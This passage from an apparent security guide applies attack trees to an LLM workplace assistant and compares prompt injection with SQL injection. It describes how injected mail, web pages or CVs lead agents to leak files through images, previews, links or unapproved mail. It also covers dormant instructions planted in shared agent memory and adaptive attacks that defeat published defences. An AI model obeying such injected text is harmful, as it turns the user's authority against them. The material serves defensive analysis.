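Schneier used made-up prices to show how this helps a defender. The cheapest way into the safe without special equipment was to bribe someone who knew the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more and the necessary bribe rises to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because another branch, presumably hiring thugs to make threats, is now the cheapest.

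He also drew a tree for reading a message encrypted with PGP, an email security program. An attacker could record the victim's typing or alter the program on the victim's disk much more easily than break the key, whether it was 1,024 or 2,048 bits long. People worried about which length to use, but a longer key only raised the cost of the most expensive branch.

Probabilities are more useful than costs for analyzing the workplace assistant. An outsider can write to it at almost no cost, and this stays true until the defender removes every alternative.

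### A probability for the workplace assistant

The rules for probabilities apply when the steps are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the chance of success at another:

- AND node: p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- OR node: p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The OR rule works out the chance that every alternative fails and subtracts it from 1.

In the tree below, an outsider wants text from one of the user's private files. All the numbers are invented.

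- **Goal: the outsider receives text from the file** (AND)
  - A mail from the outsider enters the context: 0.9
  - The model obeys the instructions in it: 0.05 per mail
  - A way out is open (OR)
    - The display loads images automatically: 0.2
    - The display fetches link previews: 0.1
    - The assistant sends mail without the user's approval: 0.3

Obeying the instructions means doing everything they require of the model, including requesting the file and producing output that contains its text. A link preview summarizes a linked page. The program has to contact the page's server to make one, so a preview can carry data out the same way an image can.

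The basic version of the assistant loads images and sends mail without approval, so a way out is always open. For this calculation, suppose that the maker has since added a switch for each of the three ways out, and that each customer company chooses its own settings. The outsider does not know the target company's settings. The figure of 0.2 is the share of companies that leave automatic images on, and the other two figures are the corresponding shares for the other two switches.

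The chance that all three ways out are closed is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504, so the chance that at least one is open is 0.496. A single email succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.496, or about 2.2%.

An outsider can easily send 50 mails, so a 2.2% risk per mail may not be minor. If each mail had its own independent 2.2% chance, at least one would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0223)⁵⁰, or about 68%. This figure is wrong because the mails are not independent: some factors, such as the image setting chosen by the company's administrator, stay the same for all 50.

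The right calculation separates the factors that apply to each mail from the one that all the mails share. Each mail has a 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 chance of entering the context and getting the model to obey. The chance that at least one of 50 does both is 1 − 0.955⁵⁰, or about 90%. Multiplying by the shared factor, the 0.496 chance that a way out is open, gives about 45%.

This 45% is an average over companies. At any one company, the chance is about 90% if a way out is open and zero if none is. The outsider has to guess which case applies, but the company can check its own settings.

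The same tree can be used to compare changes to the assistant:

| Change | Success with one mail | Success with 50 mails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | 45% |
| Halve the chance that the model obeys | 1.1% | 34% |
| Remove the mail tool | 1.3% | 25% |
| Close all three ways out | 0 | 0 |

For a single mail, halving the chance that the model obeys looks slightly better than removing the mail tool. Over 50 mails it is clearly worse, because the outsider gets 50 tries at the model, while the mail tool is either available for all of them or for none. With 200 mails, halving the chance that the model obeys would lower the outsider's chance of success only from about 50% to 49%. A red team that reported success rates for single attempts could therefore lead the owner to choose the weaker repair.

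### Repeated attempts and shared causes

The calculation for 50 mails has a general form. Let s be the chance that the conditions fixed for the whole campaign favour the attacker. Let r be the chance that one attempt gets past everything that varies between attempts. After n attempts, the chance of at least one success is

s × (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ)

As the number of attempts grows, this approaches s but never exceeds it, while the mistaken calculation approaches 100%. For 500 mails to the assistant, the mistaken calculation gives near certainty, but the correct figure is still just under 50%.

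Deciding which conditions are fixed takes some knowledge of the product, and the choices made above may be wrong. If the 0.9 for delivery reflects a spam filter that blocks some senders altogether, delivery is fixed too, and the figure for 50 mails falls to about 41%. If the model always responds to a given text in the same way, sending 50 copies of one mail only makes it almost certain that a copy arrives, and the outsider's chance of success stays at about 2.5%. An outsider who rewrites the mail each time gets closer to 50 separate tries. To predict the result of a campaign, the tester therefore needs to know how correlated the attempts' failures are, as well as the success rate per attempt.

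Shared causes also matter within a single attempt. Suppose an attack has to get past two filters, each of which misses one attack in ten. If their misses are independent, one attack in a hundred gets past both. If both filters use the same model and miss the same attacks, one in ten gets past both, so the second filter adds no protection.

A shared cause can help the defender at an OR node. Careless administrators may leave all the assistant's switches on while careful ones turn everything off, so the ways out tend to be open at the same companies. In the extreme case, every company that allows images or previews also allows unapproved mail, and only 30% of companies have any way out open, compared with 49.6% if the switches were set independently.

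Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, considers a shared cause on a larger scale. An organisation runs the same agent on developers' laptops, test servers and cloud accounts, and all the copies use an add-on or a shared memory that contains a dormant destructive instruction. Months later, an ordinary-looking email activates it. The agents fail together for one reason, so multiplying their small individual chances of failing that day would make the event look impossible when it isn't.

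### When a leaf appears twice

An analyst could draw the assistant's tree with three complete attacks under the root, one for each way out. "A mail enters the context" and "the model obeys" would then each appear three times. The same combinations of steps would still reach the goal, but the calculated probability would be wrong. The three branches have probabilities of 0.9%, 0.45% and 1.35%, and the OR rule combines them into 2.7% instead of 2.2% because it treats the three appearances of "the model obeys" as independent chances when they are the same event.

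Repeating a leaf under an AND node causes a different error. The cost rule counts the same preparation twice, and the probability rule multiplies the leaf's probability by itself, so a step with a 0.9 chance of success counts as 0.81.

In the assistant's case, the analyst can move the repeated steps up the tree, as in the first version. Where this is impossible, the analyst can draw the shared leaf once and connect it to both places. This turns the tree into a *directed acyclic graph*, in which a node may have several parents but no path leads back to its start. To get the right probability for the goal, the analyst calculates it once assuming the shared leaf holds and once assuming it does not, then weights each result by how likely that case is and adds the two.

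Each additional shared leaf can double the number of cases. Kordy and colleagues note that most calculations on a tree take time proportional to the number of nodes, but that on graphs with shared leaves the time can in theory grow exponentially, though it is usually acceptable in practice. *Bayesian networks*, which store a table at each node with probabilities for every combination of its causes, can handle the dependencies between branches systematically.

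### Adding order, the attacker's choices and defences

An ordinary AND node doesn't specify the order of its steps. When steps must happen in sequence, analysts use an *ordered AND*, also called a sequential AND. In the assistant, for example, an email has to enter the context before the model can follow its instructions. The probability that all the steps succeed is still the product of their probabilities, as long as each one assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The order can change the cost, because an attacker who sees an early step fail can skip the expense of the rest. A defender who notices an early step also has some time to block the next one.

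The OR rule for probabilities assumes that the attacker can try every alternative. Kordy and colleagues describe a 2005 proposal by Yager to model an attacker who picks only the alternative most likely to succeed, which Yager thought was more realistic in most situations. An outsider who could use only one way out of the assistant would choose unapproved mail, which has a 0.3 probability of success, and an attack with 50 mails would then succeed with a probability of about 27%. For email attacks, the OR rule's assumption is probably closer to the truth, because sending one more mail takes so little effort.

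Buldas and his co-authors go further and ask whether the attack is worth the attacker's trouble. Their 2006 method gives each leaf a cost, a chance of success and expected penalties, and calculates what the attacker can expect to gain:

Outcome = −Costs + p × (Gains − π) − (1 − p) × π⁻

Here π is the average penalty after a successful attack, and π⁻ the average penalty after a failed one. At an OR node, the attacker takes the branch with the highest outcome. An attack with a negative outcome counts as unlikely. In one of their examples, the attack costs $14,000, succeeds one time in ten and would bring in $150,000. With average penalties of $2,000 after success and $1,000 after failure, the outcome is −$100, so a rational attacker would not attack.

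This result is unreliable because raising the chance of success from 10% to 10.1% makes the attack profitable, and nobody can estimate such a chance that precisely. The method still helps explain why email attacks on an assistant are so attractive. They cost a tiny fraction of $14,000, so even a small chance of obtaining a valuable file makes them profitable, unless the sender is likely to be caught.

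An *attack-defence tree* includes the defender's measures, attached to the steps they make harder. The analyst can then recalculate the values at the goal for different sets of defences.

### From trees to attack graphs

People usually draw an attack tree by hand for one goal. An *attack graph* can cover many starting points and goals, and a program usually generates it from a description of the system. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) describes two main kinds. In a state graph, each node is a possible state of the whole network, so the number of nodes can grow exponentially with the number of conditions. Twenty conditions that can each be true or false allow more than a million states. In an attribute graph, each node is a single condition or vulnerability, so twenty conditions need only twenty nodes, plus others for the attack steps that connect them.

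MulVAL, an open-source program that produces attribute graphs, works from facts and rules. A fact about the assistant might be that its display loads images from any server. A rule states a conclusion and its conditions. For example, a file can leak if outside text reaches the context, the model is open to injection and there is a way to send data out. The conditions of a rule work like the branches of an AND node, and two rules with the same conclusion work like the branches of an OR node. MulVAL applies the rules until they produce no new conclusions. If an administrator changes a setting, the analyst updates one fact and reruns the program.

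Unlike trees, general graphs can also contain loops, which matter when an infected agent can infect others. Matsuoka gives an invented example with two classes of agent, in which an infected agent infects, on average, fewer than one other agent of its own class, so the infection would die out in either class alone. But the classes also infect each other, which makes the overall growth factor 1.092. Because this is above one, early spread sustains itself. Isolating the agents from outside and limiting what persists in their memory reduces the growth factor to 0.381.

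### Trees and graphs for LLM systems

*MATRA* (2026), a case study of the agent OpenClaw, gives the clearest method for drawing an attack tree of an LLM system. It puts a harmful impact at the root and divides it into objectives, such as manipulating the model's behaviour or extracting data. Each objective has techniques under it, taken from catalogues such as OWASP's and MITRE's, and each technique has under it the places in the system where an attacker could use it. The analyst finds those places using the data-flow diagram and its trust boundaries, so a threat model that already has this diagram supplies much of the tree.

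Other researchers use LLMs to build attack trees and graphs. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a system of LLM agents that produces attack trees at the design stage, links their steps to known techniques and suggests defences. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) uses AI to write MulVAL rules from descriptions in ordinary language, because tailoring the rules to a new kind of system is the hard part. MulVAL then does the deduction. This division of labour is sensible because MulVAL will combine the rules correctly, but a rule that the AI gets wrong will still produce a wrong graph.

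In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) return to their LLM-based healthcare assistant and build attack-defence trees for three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking patient records and blocking access to them. They model each attack as a precondition that gives the attacker a foothold, followed by the attack itself. For each leaf, they look for a similar publicly recorded vulnerability and use its exploitability score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard. An OR node takes the highest score among its children, and both kinds of AND node take the lowest.

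The prompt-injection path for the first goal scored 3.89, the highest score the exploitability formula allows. Making one precondition harder had little effect, because the attacker could use another. Making all five harder reduced the score to 1.62, while defending only against the injection itself reduced it to 2.22. Doing both gave 1.62 again, because a path's score is the score of its hardest part.

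These results follow from how Nagaraja and Bahsi drew and scored the tree, and were not checked against any attacks. The five preconditions are a hijacked user account, a hijacked machine, stolen keys, an intercepted connection and a malicious user. An outsider who emails the workplace assistant needs none of them, so hardening preconditions would lose its advantage for that product.

One scoring rule can also lower a path's score when the attacker gains options. Under this rule, the attack step counts as difficult unless most of its listed preconditions are easy. The step has four easy preconditions and one difficult one, and the path scores 3.89. Adding three difficult preconditions would lower the score to 2.22, even though the attacker could still use the four easy ones.

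When Nagaraja and Bahsi added the impact on patients, many quite different paths scored about 7.5 out of 10. They concede that the absolute score matters less than how it changes with defences and where the tree shows weaknesses. For example, prompt injection and errors in coordinating the assistant's tasks had the same score, but the prompt injection path depended mainly on users' devices and weak safeguards around prompts, while the coordination path depended mainly on missing integrity checks between components.

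Gandhi and colleagues extended MulVAL to applications in which several LLM agents work together, and tested it on a trip planner and an automatic email responder. In the trip planner, one agent passed on an instruction in the request without checking it, a second followed it to a malicious website, and a third wrote an itinerary that sent the traveller to a dangerous place. The generated graphs contained the attack paths that the researchers had demonstrated on both applications, but the researchers had written rules for those specific scenarios. The result therefore shows that a graph can represent such attacks, but not that the method would find one nobody had thought of.

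Their risk score for a path multiplies the likelihoods of its steps, using success rates from a database they compiled. At the time of writing, the database had 44 records from three papers and their own tests. All the agents in both applications used the same model, GPT-4o-mini. If a text that manipulates one agent is likely to manipulate the next, multiplying the agents' separate success rates will underestimate the path's risk.

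Matsuoka uses a graph without attack probabilities to find *cut sets*, combinations of defences that together block every path to the goal. The dormant instruction could arrive before an agent's release, through later tampering with its memory, or from another infected agent. Scanning the released model would catch only the first, so it is not a cut set by itself.

He also warns that any attack tree makes it easy to mistake a set of feasible steps for evidence that someone has completed the whole path. Researchers have demonstrated each step of his scenario, but on different systems and under different conditions. His search of sources up to 5 August 2026 found no public record of a complete attack.

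### Guessed numbers, missing branches and attackers who adapt

The most common objection to these calculations is that the numbers are guesses. Kordy and colleagues cite a 2003 paper by Brooke and Paige, who found it "difficult to assign useful probabilities to the events" in computer security and preferred to study how a system could fail. Buldas and his co-authors admit that the probability of a targeted attack is often very hard to estimate, because such an attack may happen only once in a given setting and companies are reluctant to share information about past incidents.

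Attack probabilities are somewhat easier to estimate for an LLM product than for a safe, because testers can send a model thousands of injected instructions and count how often it obeys, which nobody can do with bribes. The result holds only for that model and those attacks, but it is better than a guess. The analyst can then try a range of values to account for the remaining uncertainty. If the model obeyed one mail in a hundred instead of one in twenty, 50 mails would succeed with a probability of about 18%. If it obeyed one in five, the probability would be about 50%. At the low value, halving the obedience rate and removing the mail tool each reduce the probability to about 10%. At the high value, halving the rate leaves 49%, while removing the tool leaves 28%. The case for removing the tool therefore holds even if the estimate of the obedience rate, the hardest number to know, is well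 off.

Attackers who adapt are harder to account for, because the chance that the assistant will obey is no longer constant. An outsider who can see which emails get a reaction will send more like them. In the assistant's tree, this can raise the success rate no higher than the chance that a way out is open. But the attacker may also look for a way out that the defender's tree does not include.

Schneier acknowledged that an analyst may forget an attack and recommended passing the tree to someone else, over several months if necessary. Shostack is less optimistic. He points out that nobody can know how many branches a node should have. His example is a tree for opening a safe, which omits freezing the metal with liquid nitrogen and hitting it with a hammer. He thinks attack trees are very hard to create, despite their appeal, but still useful for finding and organising threats.

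The assistant's tree has a gap of this kind. With all three switches off, the model can still write an ordinary link whose address contains text from the file, and the user may click on it. Suppose the user clicks one such link in ten, which is another invented number. Fifty mails would then have about a 20% chance of success, whereas the chance calculated from the tree was zero. More accurate estimates of the other probabilities would not have revealed the gap.

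An attack tree is useful even without numbers. With the click added as a fourth way out, the tree shows three places to stop every attack in it: keep outside mail out of the context, ensure the model never obeys instructions in that mail, or close every way out. The first would defeat the purpose of a mail assistant, and the second relies on a trained tendency that nobody can guarantee. That leaves the ways out, which the owner can list and check one at a time. Giving the assistant a calendar tool that can invite outsiders would add another way out.

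## Is prompt injection the same kind of flaw as SQL injection?

In the attack tree for the workplace assistant, one way to stop every attack was to ensure that the model never follows instructions in outside mail. Web developers had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which a database runs text typed by a stranger as a command, and they have a dependable fix for it. If an equivalent fix is possible for LLMs, defenders can hope to stop prompt injection inside the model. If not, most of the protection has to come from the software around it.

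### How a database comes to obey a stranger

Programs send commands to many databases in a language called SQL. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* uses the example of a program that looks up a customer's account balance, with a query much like this one:

`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'NAME'`

The vulnerable program replaces NAME with whatever the visitor typed and sends the whole line to the database. If the visitor types "tom", the database returns Tom's balance. But nothing in the line marks which characters came from the developer and which from the visitor, and the database treats the second quotation mark as the end of the name. A visitor who types a quotation mark can therefore end the name early, and the database will process the rest of the visitor's text as part of the command. By adding a condition that is true for every customer, the visitor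 could obtain all the balances.

The cure is a *parameterised query*, which sends the command and the name separately:

`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?`

The developer fixes the command in advance, and the database only compares the name the visitor enters with the names in the table. It never parses the name as a command, so a quotation mark in it has no special meaning. If a visitor tries the same trick, the database looks up the balance of a customer whose name is the entire input. Nobody has to recognise the input as an attack, so this defence also works against tricks that nobody has thought of yet. An older defence, *escaping*, alters the characters in the input that have a special meaning in SQL. OWASP strongly discourages it because it can't be relied on to prevent every injection.

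Parameterised queries have two limits. The question mark can stand only for a value, so if the visitor's input decides which table to read or how to sort the results, the program should choose from a fixed list of permitted options. The query also doesn't check what the visitor is entitled to see. OWASP warns that an attacker can replace a legitimate value with one that the application is allowed to access but the attacker isn't. If the program doesn't check who is logged in, a visitor who types "anna" gets Anna's balance from a well-formed query.

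### What happens when an LLM reads a CV

Prompt injection works similarly in an example from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published in December 2025. A recruiter's program asks an LLM to score whether a CV meets the job's requirements and puts the CV in the same context as that request. One candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, the candidate's data has worked as a command, just as the visitor's did in the database.

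A prompt has no equivalent of the SQL placeholder to keep the CV separate from the instructions. The developer can put markers around the CV and tell the model that everything between them is data, but the markers and the explanation are also text in the context, and the model has only a learned tendency to follow them.

The CV attack is an *indirect* prompt injection, because the candidate never uses the recruiter's system. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for*. They wrote that people had previously assumed an LLM's attacker was the person typing to it. They showed that an attacker could instead leave instructions where a system would retrieve them, such as on a web page, or email them to the victim. They demonstrated attacks on real products, including Bing Chat, and on test applications built on GPT-4.

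In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the system, for example to make a customer-service chatbot abandon its task or reveal its developer's instructions. This overlaps with *jailbreaking*, in which a user tries to get a model to do what its designer has forbidden, usually to produce harmful content. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines jailbreaking as a user working against the intent of the model's designer, and prompt injection as somebody else working against the user's intent. This distinction fits the CV, but it doesn't clearly cover the chatbot user who extracts the developer's instructions.

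Indirect injection is the main concern for the workplace assistant. The assistant already works with the user's own permissions, so the user gains little by tricking it, but an outsider who tricks it can use those permissions.

### The NCSC argument

David C thinks the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a similar cure. The argument has three steps:

1. The cure for SQL injection and related flaws is an enforced line between data and instructions.
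2. An LLM has no such line, because it only ever predicts the next token from the text so far.
3. Prompt injection may therefore never have a cure of the same kind.

Parameterised queries are a good example of the enforced line. David C also applies the idea to *buffer overflows*, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, and the excess overwrites adjacent memory. An attacker can sometimes use this to run their own instructions on the computer. Some processors now label areas of memory and enforce the labels.

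According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites. But some manufacturers still develop products with the flaw after two decades of warnings, as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, complained in its *Secure by Design Alert* (2024), issued with the FBI. Attackers had recently exploited SQL injection flaws in a file-transfer application, affecting thousands of organisations. These manufacturers had failed to apply a known cure, so the alert isn't evidence that no cure exists.

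An LLM receives everything as tokens, but this doesn't prove that instructions and data can't be separated. A computer's memory also holds only bits, and the same bits could be part of a program or a photograph, yet hardware and operating systems can enforce a separation between programs and data.

A harder problem is that the model is supposed to be influenced by what it reads. In the parameterised query, the name can change which row comes back but not what kind of operation the database performs, and SQL's grammar defines the difference. In the recruitment system, the CV has to affect the score. A statement that the candidate managed forty people may properly raise it, but an instruction to approve the candidate should not. Both are ordinary English, and no grammar separates them.

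An injection also doesn't have to look like an order. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections contained no clear sign that they were meant to override the user. Some presented the attacker's task as something the system had to do before it could complete the user's, and one redefined the terms of the task. A model can't simply ignore all such text. If a supplier writes that invoices must now go to a new address, the workplace assistant should tell the user, whether the message is genuine or fraudulent.

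David C concludes that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. This judgment is based on how current LLMs work, and a future design might keep instructions and data apart. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which has good commercial reasons to want a solution, also conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

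### The confused deputy

David C suggests treating the LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead of treating prompt injection as a form of code injection. The phrase adapts a term from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a "nearly true story" about a compiler (a program that translates human-written code into a form the computer can run).

The compiler belonged to Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and saved them in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The company's billing information was in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the debugging output file. Because the compiler had permission to write in the directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing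 information.

The compiler had become a *confused deputy*, a program with legitimate authority that is induced to use it for someone who lacks that authority. This does not resemble SQL injection, because the user supplied a file name and the compiler treated it as a file name. Even a perfect separation of data from commands would not have protected the bills. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority. The user authorized it to write the debugging output, and Tymshare authorized it to write the statistics, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which authority it was using.

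Checking the file name wouldn't have been a good fix, because users had legitimate reasons to send output to other directories and the billing file was not the only sensitive one. Tymshare added a way for a program to state whose authority it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two kinds of authority. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, each of which identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use it to write the output. Someone who knew the billing file's name but had no capability for it could not make the compiler write there.

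The workplace assistant is in a similar position to the compiler, since it holds the user's authority while acting on text from outsiders. But each time Hardy's compiler wrote a file, it could distinguish saving statistics from saving debugging output, and only lacked a way to indicate which it was doing. An LLM cannot reliably report whether the user or an email prompted its request to send a message. Capabilities could limit which files and addresses the assistant can reach, but within those limits the model might still use the user's authority on an outsider's behalf. This is why David C calls an LLM "inherently" confusable, unlike an ordinary confused deputy, which is curable.

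If no cure exists, the defender has to make attacks less likely and less harmful. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, and to restrict those tools with ordinary software. A rule from a public exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista is that an LLM processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Following such rules makes the product somewhat less useful. David C also recommends logging tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries and the failed ones may give an early warning. An LLM may be unsuitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

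### What would count as a fix?

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft also think that nobody can eliminate prompt injection, but they are more hopeful about controlling it. They expect it to become like the buffer overflows of the early 2000s, a type of flaw that still occurs but that layered defences and more secure design have largely brought under control.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because they have different ideas of a fix. David C wants a mechanism that makes it impossible for data to act as an instruction, however clever or persistent the attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues aim, in practice, to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain. A model that followed instructions in one injected email in a million might meet the Microsoft standard for most products but would fail David C's.

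The comparison with buffer overflows supports both views. It shows that an industry can live with a flaw it never fully removes, but some of the defences against buffer overflows enforce exactly the kind of boundary that David C says an LLM lacks. Microsoft's forecast is therefore easier to believe if designers enforce boundaries in the harness, where ordinary software can check what a tool may do, than if they rely on the model alone. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend working on both the model and the harness.

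Developers have two main ways to make the model itself more resistant to prompt injection. They can train it to give the developer's and the user's text priority over anything in a retrieved document. They can also mark retrieved text as data, as Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz did for their chatbot. Both methods can lower an attack's success rate, but how much depends on the attacker.

### What happens when the attacker adapts

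Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. But researchers commonly test such defences with a fixed set of known attacks, or with automated attacks not adjusted to the defence. An *adaptive* attacker studies the defence and changes the attack to get past it. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

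Many of the tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office and travel tasks and some of the data it reads contains an injection. For each of 80 scenarios, a program generated an injected text and revised it based on the agent's responses, making up to 800 attempts. An attack counted as successful if any attempt worked. The table compares these attacks with a fixed, standard attack text.

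| Model and defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Median tries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B, no defence | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B, the same model trained to resist injection | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with text marked by source | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no defence | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini, with text marked by source | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |

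Against the adaptive attacker, training the Llama model mainly raised the number of tries needed, and 37 tries still take little effort. The fixed attack alone would have suggested that training had nearly solved the problem. Spotlighting, the marking method, made almost no difference for Gemini. Nasr and colleagues conclude that such defences add no robustness, but their figures for GPT-5 Mini suggest otherwise. They also say that results vary a good deal between runs of the search, so the drop from 75% to 47% may be partly luck.

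StruQ, one of the 12 defences, explicitly tries to apply the fix for SQL injection to prompts, and its name comes from "structured queries". It keeps the developer's prompt and the data in separate parts of the input and trains the model to follow only the prompt. Nasr and colleagues' attack on it succeeded in every case they tried. Most attempts against the training-based defences used text that imitated system-level instructions. Such imitation doesn't work against a parameterised query, because the text's appearance has no effect on whether the database treats it as a command.

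Filters that try to recognise injections did not do much better. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, the adaptive attack succeeded in at least 90% of scenarios against three of the four filters and in 71% against the other. Two of the filters also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Escaping in SQL has a similar weakness, because the defender has to anticipate every dangerous input. David C similarly warns against blocking known phrases, since an attacker can always rephrase. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that filters can still stop careless attackers.

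They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attacked, the program succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in every one. The best participant succeeded in 75%. A tester who uses only automated attacks will therefore miss some injections that skilled people can find.

These attackers had advantages that an outsider emailing the workplace assistant may lack. They could watch the agent's responses, and the program also received the filters' confidence scores. An outsider may see nothing after sending a message, although anyone who can get the same product can practise on their own copy. The tests also left out designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted data, because the attack could not have succeeded in most scenarios. The results are therefore evidence against defences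 that rely on the model or a filter to recognise an injection, but not against every defence.

### Success rates in 2026

Newer models do considerably better, at least on published tests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), by researchers at the security firm Gray Swan, Meta and elsewhere, reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and every model failed at least once.

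Some developers also publish injection results in a *system card*, a report on the tests they ran on a new model. In the table below, the figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6 and, in a later article, the coding results for Opus 4.8. The rest come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

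| Model | Test | Tries allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | "Very strong" attacks chosen by Gray Swan | 1, 10, 100 | 4.7%, 33.6%, 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1, 200 | 17.8%, 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attack program, no added safeguards | 1 | 7.03% |
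| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attack program, with safeguards | 1 | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark | 1, 15 | 0.5%, 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same benchmark | 1, 15 | 0.2%, 2.0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | The same benchmark | 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | The same benchmark | 15 | 20.0% |

Attack success rates are hard to interpret without knowing how the test was run. A single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time in the public competition and 4.7% of the time with Gray Swan's strong attacks. The competition counted everyone's attempts, probably including many weak ones. The coding results are worse for Opus 4.8 than for the older Opus 4.6, but the difference could equally be due to a tougher attacker or a less resistant model.

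The number of tries matters as much as the attacker. If each try against Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 tries would succeed about 99% of the time. The measured figure is 63%, so the tries are clearly not independent. Some scenarios probably resist almost every attempt while others fail quickly. This helps the defender, but an attacker with 100 tries is still far more likely to succeed than an attacker with one.

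The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is easier to trust because both faced the same benchmark. In the workplace assistant's attack tree, replacing the invented 5% with 0.2% cuts the outsider's chance of success with 50 mails from 45% to about 4%. The outsider would have to send a thousand mails, which somebody might notice, to bring it back to about 41%. This calculation assumes that the benchmark rate applies to the assistant's mail and that the model's responses to different mails are independent, and neither assumption is safe.

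Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios and, according to The Decoder, recorded no successful attacks. If the scenarios had been chosen at random, that result would still be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%. But attackers don't choose their scenarios at random, and Anthropic was testing its own model. The result is strong evidence that models can improve, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has found a cure in David C's sense.

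Tests also become outdated as attackers learn. Gray Swan has repeated its public competition several times since late 2025, with support from government institutes and major AI developers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another contest, which ran for three weeks and offered large prizes for attacks on production agent harnesses. Testing the harness is more useful to a product's owner than testing the model alone, because the harness may block a harmful tool call even when the model has followed the injected instructions.

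### When the model's output is the injection

An LLM that receives malicious text can also pass it on to a database, a browser or a *shell*, a program that runs typed commands. If the harness trusts the model's output, classical flaws such as SQL injection can occur in their original form.

Suppose the workplace assistant can also look up orders. The model takes a customer's name from an email, and the harness pastes the name into an SQL query. A stranger who controls the name can now attack the database as the website visitor did, but through the model. A parameterised query stops this completely, even if someone has manipulated the model, because the database treats whatever the model supplies as a name only. If the model also chooses how to sort the orders, the harness can check that choice against a fixed list.

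The same reasoning applies to web pages and shell commands. If the display inserts the model's answer directly into a web page, the browser may run code in the answer, a flaw known as *cross-site scripting*. The display can prevent this by encoding the answer so that the browser shows any code as text. If the harness builds a shell command around a file name supplied by the model, the shell may read part of the name as a second command. The harness can avoid the shell by starting the program directly and passing it the name as a separate argument.

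Bullwinkel and colleagues list missing input and output checks among the ordinary engineering faults that discussions of AI security tend to overlook. In one operation, they used an injected document to get a product to generate a script that called the product's internal functions. Running the script let them exfiltrate private user data. A tester who recorded only that the model had followed the document would have missed that running the script exposed the data.

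Parameterized queries, the standard defense against SQL injection, help less when the product is meant to run whatever the model writes. If an assistant composes its own SQL queries, the model's output is the whole command, so the harness has no fixed command to insert a value into. The owner can still limit the damage by following OWASP's advice on least privilege, for example by giving the assistant a read-only database account limited to the tables it needs. An injected instruction could still make the model request the wrong records from those tables.

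Even a correctly parsed request can serve the wrong person. The assistant's send tool may receive the address and the message as separate fields, so that no text in either could run as a command. But if the address came from a stranger's email, the tool would still send the user's file there, just as Hardy's compiler overwrote the bills. A scanner that looked only for unsafe parsing would miss this flaw.

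## What does privilege escalation mean in a system that acts on text?

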